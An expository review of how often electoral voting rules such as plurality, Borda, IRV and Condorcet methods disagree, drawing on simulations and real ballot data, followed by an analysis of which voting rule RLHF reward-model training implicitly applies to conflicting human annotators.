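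Borda gives last places as much weight as first places. With three candidates, a candidate's Borda total equals the number of voters, plus its first places, minus its last places. A candidate with the most first places and the fewest last places therefore wins under both plurality and Borda. The two rules can disagree only if the plurality winner has more last places than some other candidate. In the majority profile, A has 55 first places and 45 last places, while B has 35 first places and no last places.

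Plurality, Borda and anti-plurality (which elects the candidate with the fewest last places) can elect three different candidates. Suppose A has 42 first places and 46 last places, C has 38 and 29, and B has 20 and 25. Plurality elects A, anti-plurality elects B, and Borda elects C. *Further Support for Ranking Candidates in Elections*, by William Gehrlein, Dominique Lepelley and Florenz Plassmann, analyzes cases like this. When the three rules elect three different candidates and one of them is the Condorcet winner, exactly one rule has elected it. The rules' Condorcet efficiencies (how often each elects the Condorcet winner) must therefore add up to 100% in these cases. The paper concludes that asking voters for rankings brings a considerable benefit. Borda is the only one of the three rules that needs rankings, so it must elect the Condorcet winner much more often than the other two in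 these cases.

This comparison includes only elections in which no two of the three rules agree. It therefore shows which rule to prefer when all three conflict, but not how often that happens.

### What makes disagreement more likely

Voting rules are more likely to disagree in near ties because each rule uses different information from the ballots. The choice of rule makes no difference when one candidate is far ahead on first places, Borda points and head-to-head results, but a small difference between these measures can change the winner when the candidates are close.

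Adding alternatives increases disagreement even when cycles remain rare. Calia and Sivek ran 1,000 simulations for each of several two-dimensional spatial models, with voters leaving out any candidate more than twice as far away as their nearest one. With 10,000 voters, their results were:

| | Four candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| IRV misses the Condorcet winner | 6% | 16% |
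| Borda misses the Condorcet winner | 6% | 15% |
| Plurality misses the Condorcet winner | 20% | 37% |
| Plurality and Borda disagree | 24% | 46% |

The increase comes almost entirely from elections that have a Condorcet winner. Candidates close to each other split first-place votes, which hurts them under plurality and can get them eliminated early under IRV, but doesn't affect their head-to-head contests with others. The rules disagree more often in these simulations than in public elections, although cycles are about as rare in both. One likely reason is that many real candidates are minor figures who take few votes from anyone, whereas voters in the model judge candidates only by position.

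Adding voters makes cycles rarer but doesn't have the same effect on other disagreements. In the four-candidate simulations, the share of elections without a Condorcet winner falls from 2.4% with 100 voters to 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.1% with 10,000. Plurality misses the Condorcet winner about 20% of the time at all three sizes. Larger electorates remove disagreements due to chance, but they don't help a candidate who is most voters' second choice win under plurality.

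Plassmann and Tideman's simulations cover a much wider range of electorates, from 10 voters to just over a million. They generated a million three-candidate elections for each of 16 sizes and tested 14 rules. Anti-plurality rejected a majority favorite in about one in six elections with 11 voters and about one in 34 with 1,000 or more. In these larger elections, Bucklin missed the Condorcet winner almost 40 times as often as the Coombs rule, which works like IRV but removes the candidate with the most last places. Neither rule guarantees electing the Condorcet winner, so whether a rule has such a guarantee is a poor guide to how often it fails. These estimates deserve more weight than those from random ballots because Plassmann and Tideman chose the model's settings to match real rankings. This applies only to three-candidate elections, since they had not yet found settings that match real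 elections with more candidates.

Polarization can make voting rules disagree when a centrist is broadly acceptable but few voters rank the centrist first. Voting theorists call this a center squeeze. McCune and Wilson simulated it by placing three candidates and 4,001 voters on a line or in a plane, and counted how often IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda total. This happened in 1.7% of elections when voters on the line formed a single central cluster, 8.9% when they formed two equal clusters on opposite sides, and 12.1% when voters in the plane were polarized in both dimensions. IRV and Borda disagree at least this often, and probably more often, because IRV can also elect the candidate with the second-highest Borda total.

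When the two clusters on the line held 60% and 40% of the voters, the rate was again only 1.7%. Polarization alone is therefore not enough to raise it; how the voters divide and where the candidates stand also matter.

Incomplete ballots reduce the effect further. McCune and Wilson repeated the simulations with each voter having a 35% chance of ranking only their favorite, about the typical rate in competitive American elections with three candidates. In the plane with two polarized dimensions, the rate fell from 12.1% to 0.3% when they split the points for unranked places evenly. A centrist depends on second choices, which these voters don't give. If a centrist has 10% of the first places, each rival has 45%, and 35% of each rival's supporters rank nobody else, the centrist gets at most 39% of voters against either rival and loses both contests.

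McCune and colleagues found a similar effect using the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey with over 50,000 respondents. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz had earlier used the survey to place voters on a line by how strongly they identified with a party. They simulated 100,000 elections for each state, each with four randomly chosen voters as candidates, and assumed that everyone ranked all four. Condorcet winners were much closer to the median voter than IRV winners, especially in polarized states. When McCune and colleagues instead placed voters by how liberal or conservative they said they were, and included incomplete ballots, most of the difference between IRV and the Condorcet rules disappeared. More than 99% of the simulated elections still had a Condorcet winner.

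That result describes how far the winners are from the median voter. It doesn't give a disagreement rate, because two rules can elect different candidates who are equally far from the center. The survey shows only where voters place themselves, and the candidates and ballots are simulated. But together with McCune and Wilson's results, the result suggests that IRV and the Condorcet rules agree so often in American elections partly because many voters rank only one candidate. Some of those voters probably have a second choice, and if they had marked it, the rules might have disagreed more often.

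## How far can the measured rates be trusted?

Short ballots are common. They hide second choices, and the analyst must decide what a missing rank means. In Scotland's 2017 council elections, 39% of ballots ranked no more than two candidates, although the average ward has about seven, according to figures in the Electoral Reform Society's *The Power of Preferences* (2022).

### Points for unranked candidates

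IRV doesn't need to score unranked candidates, because it only moves a ballot to the next name on it. Head-to-head counts usually treat a ranked candidate as preferred to an unranked one, and ignore a ballot that ranks neither. Borda has no settled convention for unranked candidates, and the choice can change the winner. Suppose first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points, and that of 100 ballots, 48 rank only A, 40 rank B-C-A and 12 rank C-B-A. If unranked candidates get nothing, A wins with 96 points to B's 92 and C's 64. If B and C split the one point left over on each short ballot, B wins with 116 to A's 96 and C's 88. B is also the Condorcet winner, so Borda disagrees with the Condorcet rules under the first convention and agrees with them under the second.

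In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns scored 421 American elections in five ways. Three of these use the ordinary Borda scale and differ only on short ballots. With three candidates, a full ballot gives 3, 2 and 1 points in their version. The table shows what a ballot ranking only A gives, and how often each treatment misses the Condorcet winner in the 419 elections that have one:

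| Treatment | A | Each unranked candidate | Misses the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 3 | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| Untreated | 3 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Modified | 1 | 0 | 5.5% |

Borda misses the Condorcet winner between 3.1% and 5.5% of the time, depending on how short ballots are treated. The other two versions average the leftover points but give more weight to the top ranks, and they miss that winner 2.6% and 3.3% of the time. All five versions elect the same candidate in 384 elections (91%).

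The choice of version changes the Borda winner in a 2022 race for the Alaska House. Sarah Vance had 4,960 of the 9,519 first places, a majority, and 3,907 of her supporters ranked nobody else. She wins under the untreated version, but Louis Flora wins under the averaged and modified ones. The untreated version does worse in a 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, which had only two candidates. Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas 11,358, yet Thomas wins by 30,286 points to 30,226 because more of his supporters left the other candidate off. Borda should reduce to majority rule when there are two candidates, so this disagreement comes purely from how incomplete ballots are scored.

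### What complete ballots would change

The IRV winner rarely depends on the ranks missing from ballots, but the winner under another rule may. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examines 110 IRV elections in New York City, Alaska and Portland, Oregon, and uses several models of voters' preferences to fill in the ballots that ran out of ranked candidates. In 107 of the elections, doing so was very unlikely to change the outcome.

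McCune and Wilson completed real ballots in another way. If 60% of A's supporters who ranked more than one candidate put B second and 40% put C second, McCune and Wilson added B as the second choice on 60% of the ballots that ranked only A, and C on the other 40%. They then counted the elections in which the IRV winner came last of the final three candidates under Bucklin voting. In the 401 American elections, the count rose from 2 with the actual ballots to 9 with the completed ones, and in the 325 Australian elections it rose from 0 to 11. These counts cover only an extreme kind of disagreement, so they are not disagreement rates. Like the simulations with incomplete ballots, they suggest that short ballots make IRV look closer to some other rules. But some people who rank one candidate have no second choice, so completing their ballots adds a preference they don't have.

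Election officials also shorten ballots by limiting how many candidates voters may rank. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, tested such limits on 1,171 elections by ignoring every rank below a cutoff:

| Ranks counted | Elections the limit could affect | IRV winner unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
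| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |

Limiting ballots to three ranks, as Minneapolis does, changed the winner in 3.2% of these elections, twice the 1.6% rate at which IRV missed the Condorcet winner in the political elections that Calia and colleagues recounted. This comparison somewhat overstates the limit's relative effect, because Dickerson and colleagues left out every election with a first-round majority, where a limit can't change the winner. They also assumed that voters wouldn't change their top three in response to the limit. Raising the limit can change the winner and then change it back. In a North Ayrshire ward with 11 candidates, John Ferguson wins at every limit from one to ten ranks except nine, where Joe Cullinane wins.

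### Scottish ballots come from a different contest

In that study, 1,037 of the elections were Scottish contests for several seats. Recounting them as single-seat races treats a party's running mates as rivals, which splits the party's vote and makes the race look closer than it would be with one candidate per party. Dickerson and colleagues therefore expect the Scottish data to give something like an upper bound on how often short ballots matter. The data should also give something like an upper bound on how often voting rules disagree.

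McCune and Wilson give figures with and without the extra candidates. Out of 1,128 Scottish elections, each reduced to IRV's last three candidates, the IRV winner came last under another rule this often:

| Rule | All candidates | One candidate per party |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, unranked candidates split the points | 4 | 2 |
| Borda, unranked candidates get nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Borda, unranked candidates get one point each | 57 | 13 |
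| Bucklin | 26 | 16 |

Every count falls, by 38% to 77%. The drop is less uniform when McCune and Wilson complete the ballots first. Bucklin's count then falls from 62 to 37, but Borda's only from 17 to 16.

*Studying RCV methods with real election data* lists eight ways to keep a single candidate per party. Three keep the same person on every ballot, chosen by Borda total, number of mentions or number of first places. Three more use those measures to choose separately on each ballot, and the last two keep whichever of the party's candidates the voter listed first or last. Keeping the same person on every ballot removes the party from any ballot that ranks only its other candidates, while choosing ballot by ballot leaves the party there. None of the eight can recover how people would have voted if there had been only one seat to fill.

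### Voters and candidates respond to the rule

A recount applies a new rule to old ballots, so it assumes that the same candidates would have run and that voters would have ranked them the same way under that rule. Tideman wrote in 2023 that nobody had quantified how a voting rule affects which candidates run, what positions they take, or the amount and kind of strategic voting.

The Styrian exit poll suggests how common strategic voting was in one election. Of the 820 people who reported both their ranking and their vote, 113 (14%) had voted for a party other than their favorite. Darmann and Klamler think about 12.5% did so for sensible reasons, since some of the 113 chose a party they had ranked fourth or lower. Most survey-based estimates of strategic voting in other elections lie between 3% and 17%.

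These votes can raise or lower the disagreement rate. In Styria they cost the Greens first place in the official count, so a recount of the rankings, in which plurality and most other rules choose the Greens, misses a real disagreement. In Burlington, by contrast, if enough of Wright's supporters had expected him to lose and voted for Montroll, plurality would have elected the Condorcet winner, and the disagreement in the recount would have disappeared.

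Borda instead tempts voters to leave a strong rival off the ballot. Fox and Bruyns checked whether supporters of any losing candidate could have made that candidate win by leaving the winner, and everyone they ranked below the winner, off their ballots. This was possible in 22.3% of elections under averaged Borda and 46.6% under untreated Borda, but never under modified Borda. If many voters did this, it is hard to accept that it would have little effect on how often Borda misses the Condorcet winner, as Fox and Bruyns argue, because the winner being replaced usually is the Condorcet winner. Their better argument is that thousands of voters would struggle to coordinate.

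Later work has begun to quantify the effects of strategic voting, but it assumes voters' strategies and doesn't show which ones people would actually use. *Studying RCV methods with real election data* reports simulations in which a loser's supporters all move the winner to last place, or in which all voters adjust their ballots to a poll. It also checks whether the winner's supporters can reverse the damage by using the same strategy. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy concludes that IRV and the Condorcet rules mostly resist undesirable strategies. If so, the low disagreement rate between IRV and the Condorcet rules is more likely than any rate involving Borda to hold if the voting rule changes.

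The effect on candidates may be larger, and it is harder to see in the data. Under plurality, a minor candidate who might split the vote has a reason to stay out, and a party has a reason to nominate only one person. Applying plurality to a field that formed under IRV therefore probably exaggerates how often plurality goes wrong. In contrast, recounts may understate how often IRV and the Condorcet rules disagree. Tideman describes an argument by Robbie Robinette that IRV encourages candidates to position themselves away from the center, because a centrist can be eliminated early. Suppose a centrist stays out for this reason, leaving one candidate on the left and one on the right. Every rule then elects the same person, so a recount shows no disagreement, even though the centrist might have run and won under a Condorcet rule.

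*Simpler Than You Think* has some evidence that elections became closer after places adopted ranked ballots. The average margin of victory fell by 9.2 percentage points in New York City's primaries between 2017 and 2021, and by 11.4 points in Alaska's elections between 2020 and 2024. The paper warns that other things could explain this, and Alaska also switched to a new kind of primary. If ranked ballots did make races closer, elections that use them would show more disagreement between voting rules than the plurality elections they replaced. Tideman's point about candidates still stands, because the simulated candidates in the survey model by McCune and colleagues don't decide whether to run.

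### Rankings inferred from other answers

Survey researchers often build rankings from scores, so they must decide how to treat politicians a respondent didn't score. Suppose 100 people are asked about two politicians. Everyone scores Y, but only 60 score X, and 35 of those 60 prefer X. If the analyst ignores people who skipped X, X wins by 35 to 25. If the analyst places skipped names last, as Song did in his dissertation and Barbaro and Kurella did in their 59-country study, Y wins by 65 to 35. Placing skipped names last favors well-known politicians under every rule, so it probably makes the rules agree more often.

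Tied scores cause a similar problem. In the Styrian poll, over 82% of the scores on the 41-point scale were multiples of five, including zero. With only nine scores in common use, a voter who rates six parties will often give two of them the same score. The analyst must then split the vote between them, ignore it or break the tie. Missing answers also shrink the sample. In the poll, 93.2% of participants ranked all the parties, but only 85.8% scored them all. Unless the analyst applies every rule to the same respondents, some of the difference between two results may come from who answered.

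*Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* examines approval ballots from ten three-candidate elections, some of them mock elections. Only seven met the conditions of the statistical model that Regenwetter and Grofman used to infer rankings. In all seven, they found strong evidence that approval voting would have elected the Borda winner, and also the Condorcet winner where there was one. For one of the seven, though, some of the sets of rankings that fit the approvals contain a cycle. The rules might have agreed less well in the three elections that didn't fit the model, so seven out of seven may be too favorable a figure.

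### Telling a real cycle from noise

A cycle or a disagreement in a survey may be an accident of who took part. Barbaro and Kurella checked for this by resampling the ballots, a method called the bootstrap. Each resample has as many ballots as the original profile, but some ballots appear several times and others not at all. A cycle that appears in nearly every resample is unlikely to be caused by sampling noise, but one that appears in a quarter of them, as in the Peruvian presidential survey, may well be.

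The bootstrap result depends mostly on the narrowest head-to-head contests. When two candidates are nearly level, the margin between them in a resample typically varies by about the square root of the number of votes. In the cycle in Minneapolis's Ward 2, Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes out of 8,093. The margin would typically vary by about 90 votes, so roughly 42% of resamples would reverse that contest. Arab would then usually beat both rivals, and the cycle would vanish. The actual ballots do contain a cycle, but the bootstrap shows that a similar group of voters might easily not have produced one.

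Noise can also hide a cycle. In the Styrian poll, NEOS beat the People's Party by 51.3% to 48.7%, and reversing that result would create a cycle among the parties in second, third and fourth place. Resampling the 873 complete rankings would reverse it about 22% of the time, or somewhat more often with the weights included.

Noise matters much less in the American Psychological Association elections, where Regenwetter's group found almost no cycles. *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the group also found strong agreement between the rules. With more than 15,000 voters, a typical margin varies by only about 120 votes between resamples. A candidate leading 51% to 49% is 300 votes ahead and would lose that lead in fewer than 1% of resamples. The bootstrap therefore shows convincingly that sampling noise did not create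 the agreement. It can't correct for people who refused to take part or misreported their preferences, because it only resamples the recorded answers.

### Ties in small profiles

If each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two alternatives, the chance of an exact tie is 0.25% with 100,000 voters, 14% with 30 and 38% with four. When there are few voters, the way an analyst breaks ties can therefore have a large effect on the disagreement rate.

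In the three-ballot cycle, every ranked rule returns a three-way tie. If all ties are broken alphabetically, the rules never disagree on it, but if a winner is drawn at random, separately for each rule, any two rules disagree two-thirds of the time. It is safer to report two figures. The lower one counts a disagreement only when the two rules have no winner in common, and the higher one counts a disagreement whenever their sets of winners differ at all. Any fixed order for breaking ties must give a rate between the two.

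Comparing whole sets of winners also affects the measured rates. In *Partially Informed Elections*, Stein (2023) simulated elections with 100 to 2,000 voters, shortened the ballots, and counted a result as correct only if the whole set of winners stayed the same. All four rules he tested were correct less often with fewer voters. Some of that decline may come from ties that appeared or disappeared while the original winner stayed among the winners.

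### Which elections get recounted

Researchers can recount only the elections for which somebody collected and published rankings, and these are not a random sample of elections, let alone of group decisions. Of the 421 American elections in Fox and Bruyns's data, 314 come from Minneapolis, New York City, San Francisco, Alaska and Oakland. All 64 New York City elections took place in 2021. Elections in the same city and year share many of the same voters, parties and local issues, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated elections would.

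Estimated rates of rare events would be very uncertain even if every election were independent. Graham-Squire and McCune found that IRV missed the Condorcet winner in 2 of 181 elections, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 4%. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in all 328 Australian elections they studied, but this is still compatible with a long-run rate of cycles or ties of up to about 1%.

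Including one-sided races probably matters more. In Fox and Bruyns's data, 228 of the 421 elections have a candidate with a majority of first places, so plurality, IRV and the Condorcet rules can't disagree in them. The averaged version of Borda misses the Condorcet winner in 3.1% of elections overall, but in 6.3% (12 of 191) of those with a Condorcet winner and no majority favorite. Plurality and IRV differ in 6.9% of Calia and colleagues' political elections, but in 23.9% of the elections that Dickerson and colleagues used, which are mostly Scottish and exclude first-round majorities. Rates that include one-sided races are the right ones for a city deciding whether a new rule would change many of its results, but they understate the chance of disagreement in a single race with no clear favorite.

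## Which rule does language model training apply to conflicting annotators?

Companies that train language models on human judgments have to turn conflicting preferences into one standard for the model to follow. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives any response a single score, to predict the annotators' choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

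Each response gets only one score, so the fitting step settles any disagreement between annotators. The standard method works like a Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that this happens even when the designers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

### Why the standard fit amounts to a Borda count

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Take a single prompt with several responses. Let r(y) be the score of response y, and p(y, z) the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The model's prediction for p(y, z) is

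$$\sigma(r(y)-r(z)), \quad \text{where } \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts 73%. The fit chooses the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing the loss

$$L(r)=-\sum_{y\neq z} p(y,z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z)).$$

Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often, and any response can have any score, whatever the others have. Then the fit ranks the responses by their Borda totals. To see why, note that at the minimum a tiny change in any one score makes no difference to the loss. The derivative with respect to each r(y) is therefore zero:

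$$\sum_{z\neq y}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-p(y,z)\big]=0.$$

The p terms add up to y's Borda total divided by the number of annotators. Call this B(y). Now let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses z, including y itself. Since σ(0) is 1/2, the condition becomes

$$f(r(y)) = B(y)+\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda total.

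Ernst Zermelo published the equation in this proof in a 1929 paper on tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the theorem to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

In the majority profile from the opening section, 55 of 100 annotators rank three responses A-B-C, 35 rank them B-C-A and 10 rank them C-B-A. Only differences between scores matter, so B's score can be set at 0. The fit then gives A about −0.36 and C about −1.16.

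| Pair | Annotators' actual preference | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 41% |
| A over C | 55% | 69% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

B ranks first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. The predicted shares are wrong for every pair, but their totals match the actual ones. A's two shares add up to 110% in both columns, and B's add up to 135%.

No set of scores can match all three pairs. A Bradley–Terry model that matches A's slight lead over B and B's large lead over C has to predict that about 92% prefer A to C, but only 55% do. If the model were fitted only to comparisons of A and B, it would put A ahead by 0.20. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) stresses that the standard loss always favors the majority's choice on a single pair, and behaves like Borda only when one set of scores has to fit several pairs.

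The last stage of training can magnify small differences in score. It usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model produces each response with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the original model produces A, B and C equally often, a β of 1 gives B 50%, A 35% and C 16%, while a β of 5 gives B 86% and A 14%. Training raises or lowers each response's probability according to the Borda order, so B may not end up the most common. If the original model produces A three times as often as B, a model trained with a β of 1 still produces A about twice as often.

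Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the "voters" in this theorem can be anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the instructions an annotator received. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which half of the labels reflect which response is more helpful and half which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both combined, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the one trained on both. This experiment shows that a single score blends the two standards, but it doesn't test whether the blend is exactly Borda's. In a separate simulation with one-dimensional alternatives,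 the learned scores closely matched the Borda scores.

### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

When several annotators have judged the same pair, engineers may keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's votes as noise. Discarding those votes changes the voting rule, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

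In the majority profile, the shares of 55%, 55% and 90% all become 100%. B(y) is then the number of opponents that y beats, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Ranking by number of wins is Copeland's rule. A now comes first, because B's 90% victory over C counts no more than A's 55% victory over B.

When every contest is unanimous, moving the scores further apart always improves the fit, so no finite set of scores is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. The proof still works because the penalty only adds a term λt to f(t), so f is still increasing. With λ at 0.1, the majority labels give scores of about 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C.

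In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing many of voting theory's standard tests. They observe that usually at most one annotator labels each pair. The recorded share of annotators who prefer a given response is then always 0% or 100%, as with majority labels, and the fitted model ranks the Condorcet winner first if there is one.

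But that is the Condorcet winner among the recorded labels, which may differ from the annotators' Condorcet winner. Suppose one randomly chosen annotator judges each pair in the majority profile. B wins both of its contests 40.5% of the time, A 30% and C 4.5%. The labels form a cycle the other 25% of the time. Even if a separate panel of three, five or seven annotators judges each pair, B is more likely than A to win both contests. A overtakes B only when each panel has nine annotators.

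A real reward model also uses the same parameters to score many similar prompts. If different annotators label similar pairs, their single labels probably average out to something like vote shares, and training would again follow the Borda rule. Xiao and colleagues' explanation therefore doesn't seem to me to fully account for which rule applies to a population of annotators.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), by Gokul Swamy and colleagues, compares reward-based training to Copeland's rule rather than Borda's. The two descriptions don't conflict in the paper's example, because every share in it is 0%, 50% or 100%, and Borda and Copeland always give the same ranking with such shares.

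### Irrelevant responses and near-copies

In the majority profile, B beats A only when C is present, so it matters how often C appears in the comparisons. Suppose engineers draw the two responses for each comparison at random, and C makes up a share w of the draws. B's average share of the vote exceeds A's by

$$0.35\,w-0.05\,(1-w),$$

which is positive only if w is more than one-eighth. If C appears less often than that, A comes first, although no annotator has changed their mind about anything.

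Near-copies of a response, which voting theorists call clones, can have the same effect. Suppose there is one version each of A, B and C. Then C makes up a third of the responses, and B comes first. If the language model also produces six paraphrases of A, C makes up only a ninth, and A comes first. Halpern and colleagues argue that this problem is especially likely to arise with language models, because they tend to word the same answer in many slightly different ways. The number of versions then reflects how engineers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer.

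Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed a fix in 2025, which Halpern and colleagues describe. Their method treats responses as points in a space where similar responses are close together. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Paraphrases are close together, so they split the weight of their region. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that adding a near-copy then barely changes the other responses' scores, as long as people's preferences change gradually from one response to a similar one.

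If A, B and C each occupy a third of the space, this weighting puts B back in first place however many paraphrases of A there are. But someone still has to decide how to measure similarity and how far the space extends, and those choices can change the winner. For example, A wins if C's region covers less than an eighth of the space.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response, so they can judge responses no annotator has seen. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig discuss such differences from ordinary elections in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024). Because of these shared parameters, a reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order to every annotator, which Borda never does.

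Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The example below uses their construction with specific numbers. It has six responses with two features each. Sixty percent of annotators rank the responses D, D′, E, E′, F′, F, and the other 40% rank them F′, F, E′, E, D′, D.

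| Response | Features | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 1 | 0.53 |
| D′ | 1.9, 1 | 0.51 |
| E | 1, 1 | 0.31 |
| E′ | 0.9, 1 | 0.29 |
| F | 0, 0 | 0 |
| F′ | −0.1, 0.05 | −0.02 |

Every annotator prefers F′ to F, but the best Bradley–Terry fit, with weights of about 0.22 and 0.09, ranks F higher. To rank F′ higher, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first, which would fit this pair slightly better and many of the other 14 pairs worse. The linear model can get the order right, since weights of 1 and 4 reproduce the majority's whole ranking, but minimizing the standard loss doesn't produce those weights.

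Ge and colleagues showed that the same failure can occur with any loss in a broad class that includes most common choices. Training on majority labels solves part of the problem, because the fitted model then reproduces the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear model can express it. However, Ge and colleagues also proved that any linear rule that uses only the winner of each contest will violate unanimous preferences in some cases.

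Ge and colleagues' own solution fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the responses that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins. This guarantees both properties, and a computer can find the ranking efficiently. They present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it trains better language models.

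The linear example is a simplification, because perfect unanimity is rare and many reward models learn their features along with the weights. But Halpern and colleagues report that Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy showed in 2026 that the failure also occurs in richer reward models. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), Hollender and Kraiczy also found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss so that it respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

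Dong and colleagues warn that more detailed features can create a different problem. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. If a reward model's features don't distinguish X from Z, it has to predict an even split between them, even though two-thirds of annotators prefer Z. With features that distinguish all three, the model has to fit a cycle, which no set of scores can match. In experiments with synthetic data and three real datasets (joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers), the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

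### Losses that imitate other rules

Engineers can also change the voting rule by changing the loss. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the penalty for getting a comparison wrong keeps growing as the scores move further apart, so lopsided contests strongly affect the fitted scores. An and colleagues propose a loss whose penalty levels off. It is close to 1 for each annotator's choice that the scores contradict and close to 0 for each choice they match. The total is therefore close to the number of disagreements, which Kemeny's rule uses to compare rankings. In the majority profile, the order A-B-C contradicts 100 of the 300 individual preferences and B-A-C contradicts 110, so A comes first.

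An and colleagues also propose a "soft Copeland" loss, but they prove only that it favors the majority's choice on any single pair, not that it follows Copeland's rule. When one set of scores has to fit several pairs, the sharpest version of this loss adds up the sizes of the majorities that the ranking agrees with, and maximizing that sum is again Kemeny's rule. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules can pick different winners only when there is no Condorcet winner. An and colleagues have so far tested their losses only on synthetic data.

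### Nash learning

With either kind of loss, the reward model still gives each response a single score, and scores can't represent a cycle. If annotators split evenly between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the model should give all three responses the same score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) points out that in practice, random variation in training is likely to put one slightly ahead, and the language model will then favor it for no good reason.

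In Nash learning from human feedback, engineers fit a model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer each, instead of giving each response a score. They then set up a game in which two language models are each rewarded for responses that people would prefer to the other's. They train toward the equilibrium of this game, usually by having a model play against versions of itself. At the equilibrium, no other model could produce responses that people prefer to the equilibrium model's more than half the time.

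Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this amounts to a voting rule known as a maximal lottery, which elects a set of probabilities instead of a single winner. Let M(y, z) be the number of annotators who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery p is a set of probabilities for which

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,M(y,z)\ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every response } z.$$

On average, a response drawn from the lottery at least ties with any fixed alternative. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it, so A has a 100% probability in the majority profile.

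In a cycle of three, a maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the size of the majority between the other two. In the Minneapolis Ward 2 cycle, for example, it would give Worlobah 71%, Arab 23% and Gordon 6%. Worlobah gets the most because the majority between Arab and Gordon was by far the largest. A lottery would be an odd way to fill a council seat, but it makes more sense for a language model, which answers the same kind of question many times and can vary its responses.

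Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the probability the lottery gives to the others, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are. Real systems also penalize the model for moving away from the original model, as RLHF does, so the trained model only approximates the lottery.

### Compromise or majority?

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's choice, such as B in the majority profile, as the response that no group strongly objects to. This is an advantage for a chatbot that gives millions of people the same kind of answer. The usual objection is that Borda rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

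Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should give the response a majority wants, and that adding an irrelevant alternative shouldn't change its answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If 26 of A's 55 supporters claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people who rate a chatbot's answers because they want to change its behavior might do it.

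Much of the disagreement is about how strongly people hold their preferences, which comparisons don't show. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their middle choice at v and their last at 0. In the majority profile, A's average value is 0.55 and B's is 0.35 + 0.65v, so B is better on average if v is more than about 0.31. Borda in effect sets v to 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar three-way example in which a majority strongly prefers one response, which has by far the highest average value, but Borda elects another.

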